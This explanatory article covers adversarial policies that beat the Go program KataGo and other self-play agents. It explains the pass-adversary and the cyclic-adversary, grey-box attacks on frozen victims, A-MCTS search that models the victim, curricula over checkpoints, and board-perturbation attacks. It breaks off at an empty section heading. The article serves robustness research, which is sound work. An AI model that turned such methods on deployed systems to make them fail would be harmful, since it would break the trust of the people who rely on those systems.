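# Exploits against superhuman game-playing AIs found by studying frozen copies

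## What does it mean to exploit a program that is stronger than any human?

Exploiting a program that is stronger than any human means beating it by using legal moves to make it blunder, without being the better player overall. Deep Blue defeated the human world champion at chess in 1997, and in 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero had reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games. Some superhuman programs still lose to far weaker opponents who have found a flaw and know how to trigger it again.

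The best-studied case is KataGo, a free Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to human amateurs. The program under attack is called the victim, the opponent built to beat it is the adversary, and the adversary's way of playing is an adversarial policy. Wang and colleagues found theirs using a frozen copy of KataGo, one that does not learn from its games against the adversary. Understanding their result requires a little knowledge of Go, an outline of how these programs choose moves, and a few definitions from game theory.

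### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Black starts, and a stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. Stones of one colour that touch horizontally or vertically form a string, and the empty points next to a string are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board and two in a corner. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy string captures it and removes all its stones from the board. Go players usually speak of groups, a looser term that also covers nearby strings that can be connected if necessary. A group that forms a ring is called cyclic, and the more powerful of the two attacks on KataGo targets these groups.

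A surrounded group survives if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture it, the opponent must fill all its liberties, including both eyes. But a stone placed in either eye has no liberties and captures nothing, because the group still has the other eye, so the stone is removed (many rule sets forbid the move). If the group has only one eye, the opponent can fill the outside liberties and then capture the group by playing in the eye. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is therefore usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board. If two neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes, each side races to capture the other. In simple cases, the group with more liberties wins, and if they have the same number, the side that moves first wins.

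A player may pass on any turn, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, a player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point in a region that touches only their colour. Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* states this rule precisely enough for a computer. White usually gets a fixed bonus, the komi, for moving second. If Black finishes with 185 points and White with 176, a komi of 6.5 raises White's score to 182.5, and Black wins by 2.5.

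People rarely bother to capture dead stones. They pass, agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. A computer that applies the rules literally skips this step, which can change the score a lot. Suppose a White area of 30 connected empty points contains one hopeless black stone. Two humans would remove the stone and give White 31 points. The computer would give the empty points to nobody, because they touch both colours, and one point to Black for the stone, a swing of 32 points. Under this scoring, White has to capture the stone before passing.

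KataGo trained on a version of these rules that does not require players to capture enemy stones inside pass-alive territory. A group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with an unlimited run of consecutive moves (KataGo rules page, 2021). Everywhere else the literal count applies, and Wang and colleagues found a second, simpler attack that gets KataGo to pass too early.

### How the programs choose a move

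KataGo descends from AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero reached superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) using one method for all three. A textbook, *Learning to Play* (2026), credits it as the first program to be both general and strong. AlphaZero's core is a neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for every legal move, roughly how likely each is to be good, and a single number that estimates the expected result. The parts that produce these outputs are usually called the policy network and the value network, although in AlphaZero and KataGo one network produces both.

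The network alone can play, and KataGo's plays well. Most of the program's strength comes from adding tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. The search proceeds in small steps called playouts. Each playout starts at the current position, walks down through positions already in the tree, adds one new position at the end and asks the network to evaluate it. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives the rule for the walk. At every fork the program takes the move $c$ with the highest

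$$V(c) + 1.1 \times P(c) \times \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1+N(c)}.$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move, and $V(c)$ is the mean of the values found so far beneath it. $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has already taken the move, and $N_{\text{all}}$ is the sum of these counts over every move available from the same position. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, while the second favours moves to which the policy network assigns high probability but which the search has tried relatively little.

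For example, suppose move A has a policy probability of 60% and an average value of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, while move B has a probability of 1% and scored 0.40 on its only visit. After 100 total visits, the formula gives A about 0.67 and B about 0.46, so the search stays with A. B does not get a second visit until roughly 1,550 total visits, so a search of 1,000 visits will miss it even if it is the winning move.

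The number of visits per move is the standard measure of how much a program looks ahead. When the search stops, the program generally plays the move with the most visits. The original AlphaZero used 800 playouts per move in training.

The network learns from self-play, in which the program plays both sides of every game. AlphaZero began with random settings and so with random moves. After each game, training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

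$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value estimate $v$ towards the actual result $z$. The second pulls the move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of search visits each move received, and the third keeps the parameters small. Search improves on the raw network, the network learns to imitate the search, and the next round of search starts from a better network. Wu trained KataGo to surpass the best open Go programs of the time in 19 days, using at most 28 graphics processors and 4.2 million self-play games.

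The program trains on positions that its own moves lead to. Wu, like DeepMind before him, added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search so that the program would consider some unexpected moves. Even so, the kinds of positions that neither side ever plays toward will rarely appear in the training data.

### What "superhuman" measures

A program counts as superhuman here if it would beat the strongest human players in nearly all ordinary games. Whether the word still suits a program with a known exploit is a separate dispute. The evidence that a program is superhuman is often indirect. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero against Stockfish, a champion chess program, rather than against grandmasters, and AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games.

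Wang and colleagues had to estimate KataGo's level by a similar chain. They started with ELF OpenGo, a Facebook Go program that won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. They then worked out how KataGo compares with ELF OpenGo and how much each increase in search adds. On the Elo scale they used, a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of games, and the best human at the time was rated 3,845. They estimated KataGo's strongest well-tested network at about 2,738 with no search, the level of a weak professional. With 8 playouts per move it reached about 3,063, inside the world's top 500, and beyond 128 playouts it was superhuman. At 512 playouts the estimate was 4,500, which would mean winning around 98% of games against the top human.

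These figures are rough, since a record of 20 wins and no losses is statistically compatible with a true win rate of 83%, and the extrapolations add further error. But the margin at 512 playouts is over 600 points, and the main attacks faced KataGo at thousands of visits per move or more. A greater weakness is that the figures assume Elo ratings are transitive, as Wang and colleagues openly state. Under this assumption, if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C by a predictable amount, and the exploits are cases where this fails.

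### Best response and exploitability

Ratings measure how well a player does against a pool of opponents. Game theory has a separate measure of how well a player does against the opponent best able to beat it. The simplest setting for this measure is a two-player zero-sum game, such as Go, chess or two-player poker, where whatever one side wins the other loses.

Let $u(\pi,\sigma)$ be the average payoff to a player who uses strategy $\pi$ against an opponent who uses $\sigma$. A best response to $\pi$ is the strategy $\sigma$ that makes this payoff as low as possible. The minimax value of the game,

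$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\, u(\pi,\sigma),$$

is the most that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. The exploitability of $\pi$ is the shortfall from that guarantee:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma}\, u(\pi,\sigma).$$

Exploitability is zero for an equilibrium strategy and positive for any other. When the two seats differ, for example because one side moves first, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the shortfalls from both seats.

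In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, a tie scores 0, and the minimax value is 0. Suppose a frozen player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, for an average of 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 a game. Always playing rock averages 0 and always playing scissors averages −0.10, so paper is the best response and the frozen player's exploitability is 0.10. A player who chooses each option a third of the time is at the equilibrium and averages 0 against every opponent, including weak ones.

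| Average payoff to | against always rock | against always paper | against always scissors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen player (40/30/30) | 0 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Equilibrium player | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Average strength depends on who the opponents are. In a club whose members together play scissors 40% of the time and rock and paper 30% each, the frozen player earns 0.01 a game and the equilibrium player earns 0. A ranking based on results in that club would correctly put the exploitable player first, but it wouldn't show how that player does against someone who always plays paper.

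Timbers and colleagues found a starker gap in Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game. They trained a player with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and it lost by 0.72 a game to a player built to approach equilibrium. A best response would have taken 4.78 from it, summed over both seats. By this measure the trained player was slightly worse than one that acts at random, which would have lost 4.74.

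An exact best response can't be computed for Go, because it requires going through the entire game tree, which Timbers and colleagues put at about $10^{170}$ decision points. Researchers can instead train an adversary and see how much it wins, which gives a lower bound on how well the best response would do. Nobody doubts that the bound for KataGo is above zero, since perfect play at Go is infeasible and every program must have weak spots. It was unclear whether anyone could find one with reasonable effort. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have already exposed and repaired the easy ones.

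Exploitability also distinguishes poorly between programs in games that end in a win or loss. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A best response beats both every time, so both have the maximum exploitability, even though the first is much stronger. They suggest looking at how much training it takes to learn the exploit, which separates flaws that take a huge search to find from those that are found quickly.

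### Circles of results

In the table, always-paper beats the frozen player, the frozen player beats always-scissors, and always-scissors beats always-paper. Game theorists call this cycle non-transitive, and no single ranking can represent it. Always-paper, the adversary here, plays only to exploit one habit of the frozen player, which makes it far more exploitable than its victim. Its worst case is −1, compared with −0.10 for the frozen player.

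Before the attacks on KataGo, there was some reason to think that strong Go programs would rarely form circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, so that these circles are rarer near the top than among beginners. *Adversarial Policies*, by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), gave contrary evidence from a game between simulated robots, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. It found that whether the runner did better with or without seeing the blocker depended on which blocker it faced. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, and in 78% when the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. Against an adversary trained to beat the sighted runner, the sighted runner lost 86% of games, while the runner that couldn't see the blocker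 won 99%.

Wang and colleagues required an attack to be non-transitive, meaning that the adversary beats the victim but loses to an ordinary opponent that the victim beats. In their results, that opponent is a human amateur. Training a Go player that beats KataGo because it is better at Go might be an important achievement, but it would not be an exploit.

### Why a frozen opponent can be studied

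Finding the flaw in the rock-paper-scissors player takes many games, because always playing paper gains only 0.10 points a game on average, while individual results range from −1 to +1. An opponent who tries it needs about 280 games before the average gain is two standard errors above zero. If the player is frozen, those results remain useful, since the odds in game 281 are the same as in game 1. A player that learns would have moved towards scissors by then, so the earlier results would no longer be a reliable guide, and an opponent still playing paper could end up losing a full point a game.

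Gleave and colleagues put the advantage formally. In a two-player game the next state depends on the current state $s$, the adversary's action $a_\alpha$ and the victim's action $a_\nu$. If the victim follows a fixed policy $\pi_\nu$, its action is just another random draw with fixed odds, and the rules of the game and the habits of the victim merge into one set of dynamics:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

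For the adversary, playing against a frozen program is a single-player problem, much like learning a maze, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. The attacker wants to overfit to the program's flaws, whereas developers who want generally strong programs try to avoid this. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, warn that candidates tested against a static opponent may overfit to its particular flaws, and they replace the benchmark opponent with a stronger one each time progress against it levels off.

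Freezing a model is normal practice. Gleave and colleagues point out that engineers of safety-critical systems validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. KataGo's networks are public, so anyone can download and run the same one that plays on a Go server. Human players already benefit slightly from facing a frozen opponent. When Wang and colleagues used rankings from such a server to gauge KataGo's strength without search, they cautioned that people there can play an unchanging bot many times and adjust to it.

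## How is an attacker trained against a frozen copy?

Gleave and colleagues showed in 2019 that a standard learning algorithm can often quickly find a way to beat a frozen opponent. Wang and colleagues adapted the method to Go, where the adversary has to account for the victim looking ahead before it moves.

### The first attacks, on simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues attacked robots in a physics simulator that another research team had trained by self-play. Each robot had trained against older versions of its opponent for between 680 million and 1.36 billion timesteps. The four games were the runner and blocker game, a penalty shootout, sumo between humanoids, and sumo between four-legged robots called ants.

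The adversary could observe the victim's actions but had no access to its network. It trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many as the victim, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected. The only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

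The reward depended only on the result, so the adversary had no incentive to learn good blocking or goalkeeping, and it learned neither. In the shootout and the runner game, it never stood up and instead lay on the ground in contorted positions that made the victim move badly. This is how the blocker reached its 86% win rate.

The method had mixed results in sumo, where an adversary that falls over loses at once. Against humanoids, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others it won only 62% and 45%, less than ordinary opponents managed. The adversary did poorly against ants. Gleave and colleagues suspect that an adversary has more power when it controls more of what the victim observes. Its joint positions make up 24 of the numbers that a humanoid victim receives, but only 15 for an ant. This compares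 only two bodies, which also differ in how easily they fall over.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would confuse these victims by trying one that moved at random and one that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games in sumo and against the runner, so the adversary needed its training to win those games. In the shootout they won 30% to 50%, so some of the adversary's success there needed no training.

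One way to repair the victim is to train it against the adversary. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, the adversary's win rate fell to around 10%, although a runner retrained on the adversary alone forgot how to get past a normal blocker. They then ran the same attack on the retrained runner, which produced a new adversary that won at least as often as the original, by lying where the runner would trip over it. Wang and colleagues also found their more powerful attack on KataGo by fixing one flaw and attacking again.

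### What the attacker has to work with

As in the robot experiments, Wang and colleagues froze the victim and restricted the attacker to legal moves, but they gave the attacker more information. It has grey-box access, which means it can submit any board position to the victim's network and read the move probabilities and the estimated chance of winning. It can't see the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

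Anyone who can run a copy of a program has roughly this much access, even if its maker has hidden the weights. The restriction is artificial for KataGo, whose networks are public, but it makes the method relevant to commercial programs that people can run without access to the weights.

The attacker needs the extra information for tree search, because a Go adversary looks ahead through positions that haven't occurred and needs the reply the victim would give in each. A robot adversary only has to react to what the victim does.

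### Training on games against the victim

The training system is KataGo's own, with a few changes. The adversary plays the frozen victim instead of itself and learns only from its own turns, a method Wang and colleagues call victim-play. Learning from the victim's turns as well would train it to imitate the victim.

The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in KataGo's strongest well-tested network, and needs about one forty-eighth as much arithmetic to evaluate a position. It starts with random weights. Starting from a copy of KataGo would have required access to its weights, and Wang and colleagues thought a random start would encourage the adversary to look for weaknesses rather than just become a stronger ordinary player.

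A side experiment suggests that an adversary's initial weights affect which exploit it finds. By then, Wang and colleagues had added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early. An adversary that began with the weights of an early KataGo network learned to exploit this rule. It set up a seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones, and KataGo had to move because the rule kept it from passing. The adversary lost when KataGo played without the rule.

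A network with random weights loses almost every game to a strong opponent, and those losses provide little information about what would have worked. KataGo's training system helps because it also trains the network to predict other things, such as which side will own each point on the board, so the adversary learns something even from games it loses. The adversary also follows a curriculum, facing a weak victim first and moving on to a stronger one after winning often enough. KataGo's public archive makes this easy because it includes checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at many stages of its training.

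The curriculum for the first attack used six checkpoints, all playing without search. It began with checkpoint 127, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and ended with checkpoint 505, the strongest with a reliable rating. The adversary moved to the next checkpoint whenever its win rate passed 50%. Checkpoint 127 was an easy first opponent. Wang and colleagues tested it without search against a script that played random legal moves and passed if that would win, and the script won every game. So even an untrained adversary could probably win some games to learn from. This training produced the pass-adversary, which wins by getting KataGo to pass too early.

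The rule against early passing stopped the pass-adversary completely. It hardly weakened KataGo, which won 456 of 1,000 games with the rule against a copy without it when neither used search. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary from scratch against the protected version, and this time the curriculum had to start lower and go much further. It had 28 stages:

- The first 11 used successive checkpoints without search, beginning with checkpoint 39, a network the same size as the adversary's.
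- The other 17 used the strongest checkpoint with more and more search, from 2 visits per move up to 131,072, usually doubling from one stage to the next. Once the victim was searching, the adversary had to win 75% of games to move up.

This produced the cyclic-adversary, which captures groups that form a ring.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkpoints in a curriculum differ in their vulnerabilities as well as in strength. As the pass-adversary trained against the final checkpoint, its win rate against checkpoint 127 dropped to around 22%, even though checkpoint 127 is the weaker player. An early form of the second attack that worked on checkpoint 39 also did badly against later ones. An attacker who has only an outdated copy of a program may therefore train against flaws that the current version doesn't have.

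### Searching with the victim's own network

In ordinary tree search, a program uses its own network to choose the moves of both sides. This is reasonable in self-play, where the opponent is the same network, but it works badly for an adversary, whose plans depend on the victim making a mistake that a good player would avoid.

Suppose the adversary can make a safe move that gives it a 30% chance of winning, or it can set a trap. If the victim replies correctly, the adversary's chance falls to 5%, and if the victim makes the mistake, it rises to 95%. An ordinary search that finds the correct reply will value the trap at about 5% and choose the safe move. But if the victim's network makes the mistake 90% of the time, the trap is really worth

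$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86.$$

Wang and colleagues changed the search so that it finds such moves. They call their version Adversarial MCTS, or A-MCTS, after Monte Carlo tree search, the type of search that AlphaZero and KataGo use. On the adversary's turns in the tree, it works as usual. On the victim's turns, it takes the move from the victim's network:

```
choose_move(p):
    start a tree containing only position p
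    repeat for each playout:
        x = p
        while x is in the tree and the game is not over:
            if it is the adversary's turn at x:
                c = the move that KataGo's usual rule picks
            else:
                c = victim_move(x)
            x = the position after c
        add x to the tree
        update the average values and visit counts along the path
    play a move, favouring those with the most visits

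victim_move(x):
    A-MCTS-S:    draw a move from the victim's policy network
    A-MCTS-S++:  do the same, after averaging the network's output
                 over rotated and reflected boards
    A-MCTS-R:    run the victim's own tree search from x
```

There is one further change. When averaging values and counting visits, A-MCTS gives each position $x$ in the tree a weight $w(x)$, so that the value of a move is

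$$V(c) = \frac{\sum_x w(x)\,\hat V(x)}{\sum_x w(x)},$$

where $\hat V(x)$ is the network's estimate for a position, or the actual result if the game is over, and the sums run over the positions beneath the move. The weight is 1 if it is the adversary's turn or the game has finished, and 0 if it is the victim's turn. This is presumably because the adversary's network has only trained on its own turns, so its estimates for the victim's turns would be unreliable.

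The three versions differ in how accurately they predict the victim and how much they cost.

| Version | Accuracy | Cost of predicting each reply |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | Close for a victim without search, but underestimates one that searches | One evaluation of the victim's network |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Also reproduces KataGo's habit of averaging over rotations and reflections, but still ignores its search | Up to 8 evaluations |
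| A-MCTS-R | Gives the right odds for a searching victim, if the settings match | A complete search by the victim |

The compute A-MCTS-R needs grows quickly with the number of visits. An adversary using 600 visits against a victim using 4,096 would need around 2.5 million victim evaluations to choose one move. Wang and colleagues therefore trained both adversaries with A-MCTS-S, which treats the victim as if it never looked ahead.

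A-MCTS-S's inaccurate predictions of the victim's moves mattered a great deal for the pass-adversary, but only in a narrow range of victim visits. Against KataGo with 8 visits per move, the pass-adversary won 15% of games with A-MCTS-S and 88% with A-MCTS-R, which predicts the victim more accurately. When KataGo had 16 visits, even A-MCTS-R won only 8%, because KataGo could then detect the trap. Giving A-MCTS-S more visits of its own didn't help.

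The inaccuracy mattered less for the cyclic-adversary as training went on. An earlier checkpoint did better with A-MCTS-R than with A-MCTS-S, but by the end of training A-MCTS-S won so often that A-MCTS-R added nothing in tests against victims with up to 128 visits. This is probably because the adversary's network had already learned which traps work on a victim that searches during the last 17 stages of the curriculum, so its search no longer had to find them during the game.

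Some evidence suggests that imitating the victim's search, even using little compute, would help against very deep search. Wang and colleagues looked at 50 games in which KataGo used a million visits per move. The adversary lost nine, five of them by blundering from a winning position. They went back to the last winning position in each of those five games and tried A-MCTS-R with different amounts of simulated search. Ten visits were enough to find the right move in two positions, 100 in three, and 100,000 in all five. Simulating 100 visits adds about 60,000 evaluations to each of the adversary's moves, which is small compared with the victim's million visits. Five positions are too few to show how much the win rate would rise, and in a separate test with full games the trend was upward but uneven.

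Wang and colleagues also propose training another network to predict the searching victim's moves, so that each prediction takes one evaluation. This network would naturally start as a copy of the victim's, which requires the victim's weights. Training it from scratch would avoid the need for the weights, but they expect that to take a very large number of games.

### What the attacks cost

Wang and colleagues converted the computing used for all this training into GPU-days, meaning days on one Nvidia V100 chip. The last row of the table shows their GPU-days divided by their numbers of games.

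| | Pass-adversary | Cyclic-adversary | KataGo's strongest well-tested network |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 GPU-days | 20.4 | 2,223 | at least 15,881 |
| Share of KataGo's training cost | 0.13% | 14% | 100% |
| Training games | 91,800 | 1.01 million | 56.6 million |
| GPU-days per 1,000 games | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.28 |

Training the cyclic-adversary took over a hundred times as much compute as training the pass-adversary, but only eleven times as many games. Each game took more compute because of the victim's search, which has to run during the attacker's training. A program that searches more positions therefore takes more compute to attack, even if the attack eventually succeeds.

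Much of the 2,223 GPU-days of training also produced only small gains. After 750 GPU-days, or 4.7% of the compute used to train KataGo, the cyclic-adversary already won 65% of games against the protected KataGo at 4,096 visits. After 1,206 GPU-days it won 94%. The last thousand or so GPU-days raised this to just under 96%, although by then it was training against victims that searched much more.

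The percentages depend on an estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. Its developers documented 6,730 GPU-days for an earlier phase of training, and Wang and colleagues scaled this up by the amount of training data used since. They assumed that the later data took at least as much compute to produce, because the networks were larger and searched more. If so, 0.13% and 14% are upper limits. They acknowledge that KataGo may have saved compute by reusing stored evaluations more often in the later phase, which could invalidate the assumption.

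### DeepMind's attack on an AlphaZero replica

Around the same time, Timbers and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, developed a very similar method for a different purpose, which was to estimate exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation. Their algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, also freezes the opponent and combines AlphaZero-style training with a search that uses the opponent's policy on the opponent's turns. It was designed to handle games with hidden information as well. In poker, for example, it calculates how likely each possible hand is, given how the opponent has played, and samples from those hands before searching. Go has no hidden information, so it doesn't need this step.

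Timbers and colleagues trained their attacker for 100,000 learning steps, an eighth of the 800,000 used for AlphaZero, with about 128 of Google's TPU chips generating games for each experiment. They point out that the prediction of the opponent needn't be exact. If the opponent is slow to run, or reveals its moves but not their probabilities, the attacker can train a substitute to imitate it. The attack will probably be weaker, but it still gives a lower bound on exploitability.

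Their target in Go was a private replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the trained attacker won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move. The training curriculum varied only the replica's amount of search, while the curriculum for attacking KataGo also went through earlier KataGo checkpoints.

It is unclear whether the replica was superhuman at 800 visits, because it had never played KataGo or any human and outsiders couldn't test it. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength from older programs with known ratings, but the estimates varied widely. Using GnuGo, a weak program, as the reference point gave 3,174 Elo, within the world's top 300. Using Pachi, a stronger one, gave either 3,419 or 3,813, depending on how strong they took Pachi to be, while the best human was at 3,845. A third estimate, based on AlphaGo's match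 with Lee Sedol, put the replica slightly above Lee. The result therefore shows that the method works on a program without KataGo's particular modifications, but it doesn't clearly show an exploit against a superhuman program.

### Attacks that change the board

Another way to look for mistakes is to edit the position. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from real games, added one or two stones that should make no difference, and checked whether the program now chose a bad move. The idea comes from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misidentify a picture. Every change to a Go board is visible, so they had to define when a change doesn't matter.

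They used a strong program with 800 simulations per move as an examiner. Let $V(s)$ be the examiner's estimate of the win rate in the original position $s$, and $V(s')$ its estimate after adding the stones. Let $Q(s',a')$ be its estimate after the program under test has played its chosen move $a'$ in the edited position. The attack succeeds if

$$|V(s) - V(s')| \le \eta_{\text{eq}} \quad\text{and}\quad |Q(s',a') - V(s')| \ge \eta_{\text{adv}},$$

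where $\eta_{\text{eq}}$ is a threshold for "no real change" and $\eta_{\text{adv}}$ a threshold for a serious mistake. The program must also have chosen a sound move in the original position. When adding two stones, Lan and colleagues required each of them to be worth no more than a pass, and in Go they placed them only inside one player's territory, where a person can easily see that they are pointless.

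The added stones could mislead the examiner too. To reduce this risk, Lan and colleagues made the examiner consider the best move from the original position, which should still be good in the new one. This even allows a program to act as the examiner for its own mistakes.

With two added stones, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against networks without search. Against KataGo with 50 simulations per move, it found a losing move in 58% of a set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. In one example, KataGo saved four of its own stones when it could have killed a much more valuable white group. When Lan and colleagues showed examples to amateur players, 90% of the examples contained an obviously inferior move.

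Wang and colleagues object that no opponent could do this in a game. If one of the two stones is KataGo's colour, the attacker has in effect chosen a move for KataGo, and an attacker who can do that could make it resign. KataGo's network also takes recent moves as input, so it receives a history in which KataGo has just played a pointless move, which it would rarely do. These objections seem right if the question is whether someone can beat KataGo, but they matter less for finding faults and training on them, which Lan and colleagues also had in mind. The positions are legal, and the correct move in them is obvious.

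Lan and colleagues objected that the pass-adversary wins only if the scoring counts dead stones that nobody has captured, and that it would lose under the usual human procedure. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo trained on those rules and was configured to use them. The objection doesn't apply to the cyclic-adversary, which captures KataGo's stones.

### Telling an exploit from a stronger player

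An attacker may have a high win rate because it found an exploit or because it plays better. The simplest way to beat a frozen KataGo would be to train another copy for longer or let that copy search more than the victim. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues also recorded how much computing the adversary used in training and during games.

Training the pass-adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, which is persuasive evidence that it wins through an exploit rather than by playing Go well. The same argument is less persuasive for the cyclic-adversary, which took 2,223 GPU-days to train. The original KataGo overtook the best open programs after 513 GPU-days, so 2,223 is easily enough to produce a very strong ordinary Go player. The case that the cyclic-adversary relies on an exploit therefore depends mainly on its results against other opponents.

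One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the pass-adversary overwhelmingly and won two games against the cyclic-adversary, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Wang and colleagues then put the cyclic-adversary on a public Go server for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and ended up ranked about 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this test. In all these games, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' replies, so it planned for moves that a novice would often not make. It might have played better with an accurate model of its opponents, but Wang and colleagues doubt that it would have won many more games, given how poorly the adversaries did even against other KataGo checkpoints. The size of the gap also makes a bad model an unlikely explanation. A player that beat KataGo through general skill would have to be stronger than any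 human, and it should still beat novices comfortably when it mispredicts their moves.

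## How did the attacks beat KataGo, and how often?

The pass-adversary got KataGo to end the game too early, and won almost every game when KataGo played without search. The cyclic-adversary captured a large group of KataGo's stones, and won most of its games even when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

### Ending the game early

The pass-adversary takes one corner and scatters weak stones across the rest of the board, which it leaves to KataGo. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones but passes before doing so, according to *Pass attack*, a page by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and KataGo scores nothing under the literal count for the empty points around those stones.

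Suppose the adversary, playing Black, holds 116 points in its corner. The rest of the board has 43 white stones belonging to KataGo, 20 hopeless black stones, and 182 empty points, and every empty region there touches at least one of the black stones. Two humans would remove the 20 stones and give White 251.5 points, including a komi of 6.5, so White would win by 135.5. Under the literal count, Black has 136 points and White has 49.5 from its 43 stones and the komi, so Black wins by 86.5.

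These margins are close to the averages in the real games. Wang and colleagues analysed 250 games against KataGo without search. KataGo lost the 247 games in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move, its network predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The network put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% in every game, but KataGo won only 1.2% of them.

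The adversary won 98.8% of these games, and its much smaller network predicted a win rate of 98.6%. A neural network can therefore learn to judge such positions by training on them.

In the main test against KataGo without search, the pass-adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. It won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. Wang and colleagues also tried simple scripts to check whether any strange play would beat KataGo. The best script played random moves around the edge of the board and won 45% of its games as White, but its wins usually depended on the komi.

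The pass-adversary won no games when KataGo used 32 or more visits per move. This is unsurprising, because a search that includes a pass by KataGo and a pass in reply by the adversary reaches a finished game that KataGo has lost.

### The dispute over the rules

Many Go players shared Lan and colleagues' view that the adversary was winning on a technicality. Several commenters in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that KataGo had really won these games. One compared the result to announcing a new rule that five stones in a row wins and then beating KataGo under that rule.

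Some also claimed that KataGo had trained under different rules from those in the test. Its training rules did excuse it from capturing dead stones inside pass-alive (completely safe) territory, but its territory in these games wasn't pass-alive, so it would have lost under those rules too. One commenter withdrew the claim after looking up the definition. Tony Wang, the paper's first author, pointed out in the same discussion that KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, and that it would not have won the published examples under any area-scoring rule set it has ever supported.

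Another suggestion was that KataGo passed early because its developers had made it polite to human opponents. KataGo has an option that encourages passing when the game seems to be over, but Wang and colleagues had switched it off. They chose the rule set for the test because none was more common in KataGo's training, but David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimated that it made up only a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting variants whose differences shouldn't matter here.

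A more persuasive criticism is that hardly anyone uses KataGo without search. One commenter on LessWrong argued that the network suggests moves for the search to check, so it doesn't need to get everything right by itself. Training it to handle such rare positions might make it slightly weaker in normal ones. Wu tried to reproduce the attack and found that the network alone was vulnerable, but that even a tiny amount of search stopped the losing passes. The adversary could still win at 8 visits by simulating KataGo's search, but people normally use far more. The pass attack therefore exposes a real flaw in the network, but the flaw has little effect on KataGo in ordinary use.

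### Forbidding the early pass

Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick and attacked again. Their patch prevents KataGo from passing while it has legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. It also prevents KataGo from playing inside that territory, because being forced to keep moving could otherwise make it fill its own liberties and lose the stones.

The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, which confirms that its wins had depended on the early pass. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, both with and without search. At 2,048 visits, the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one.

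The patch has limits as a general defence, though. It relies on hand-written knowledge of Go, and someone had to know about the flaw to write it. It also makes KataGo play on long after a game is decided, which annoys human opponents. Its main use in the research was to stop new adversaries from learning the same trick, and the next adversary learned to capture loops of stones instead.

### One game from bait to capture

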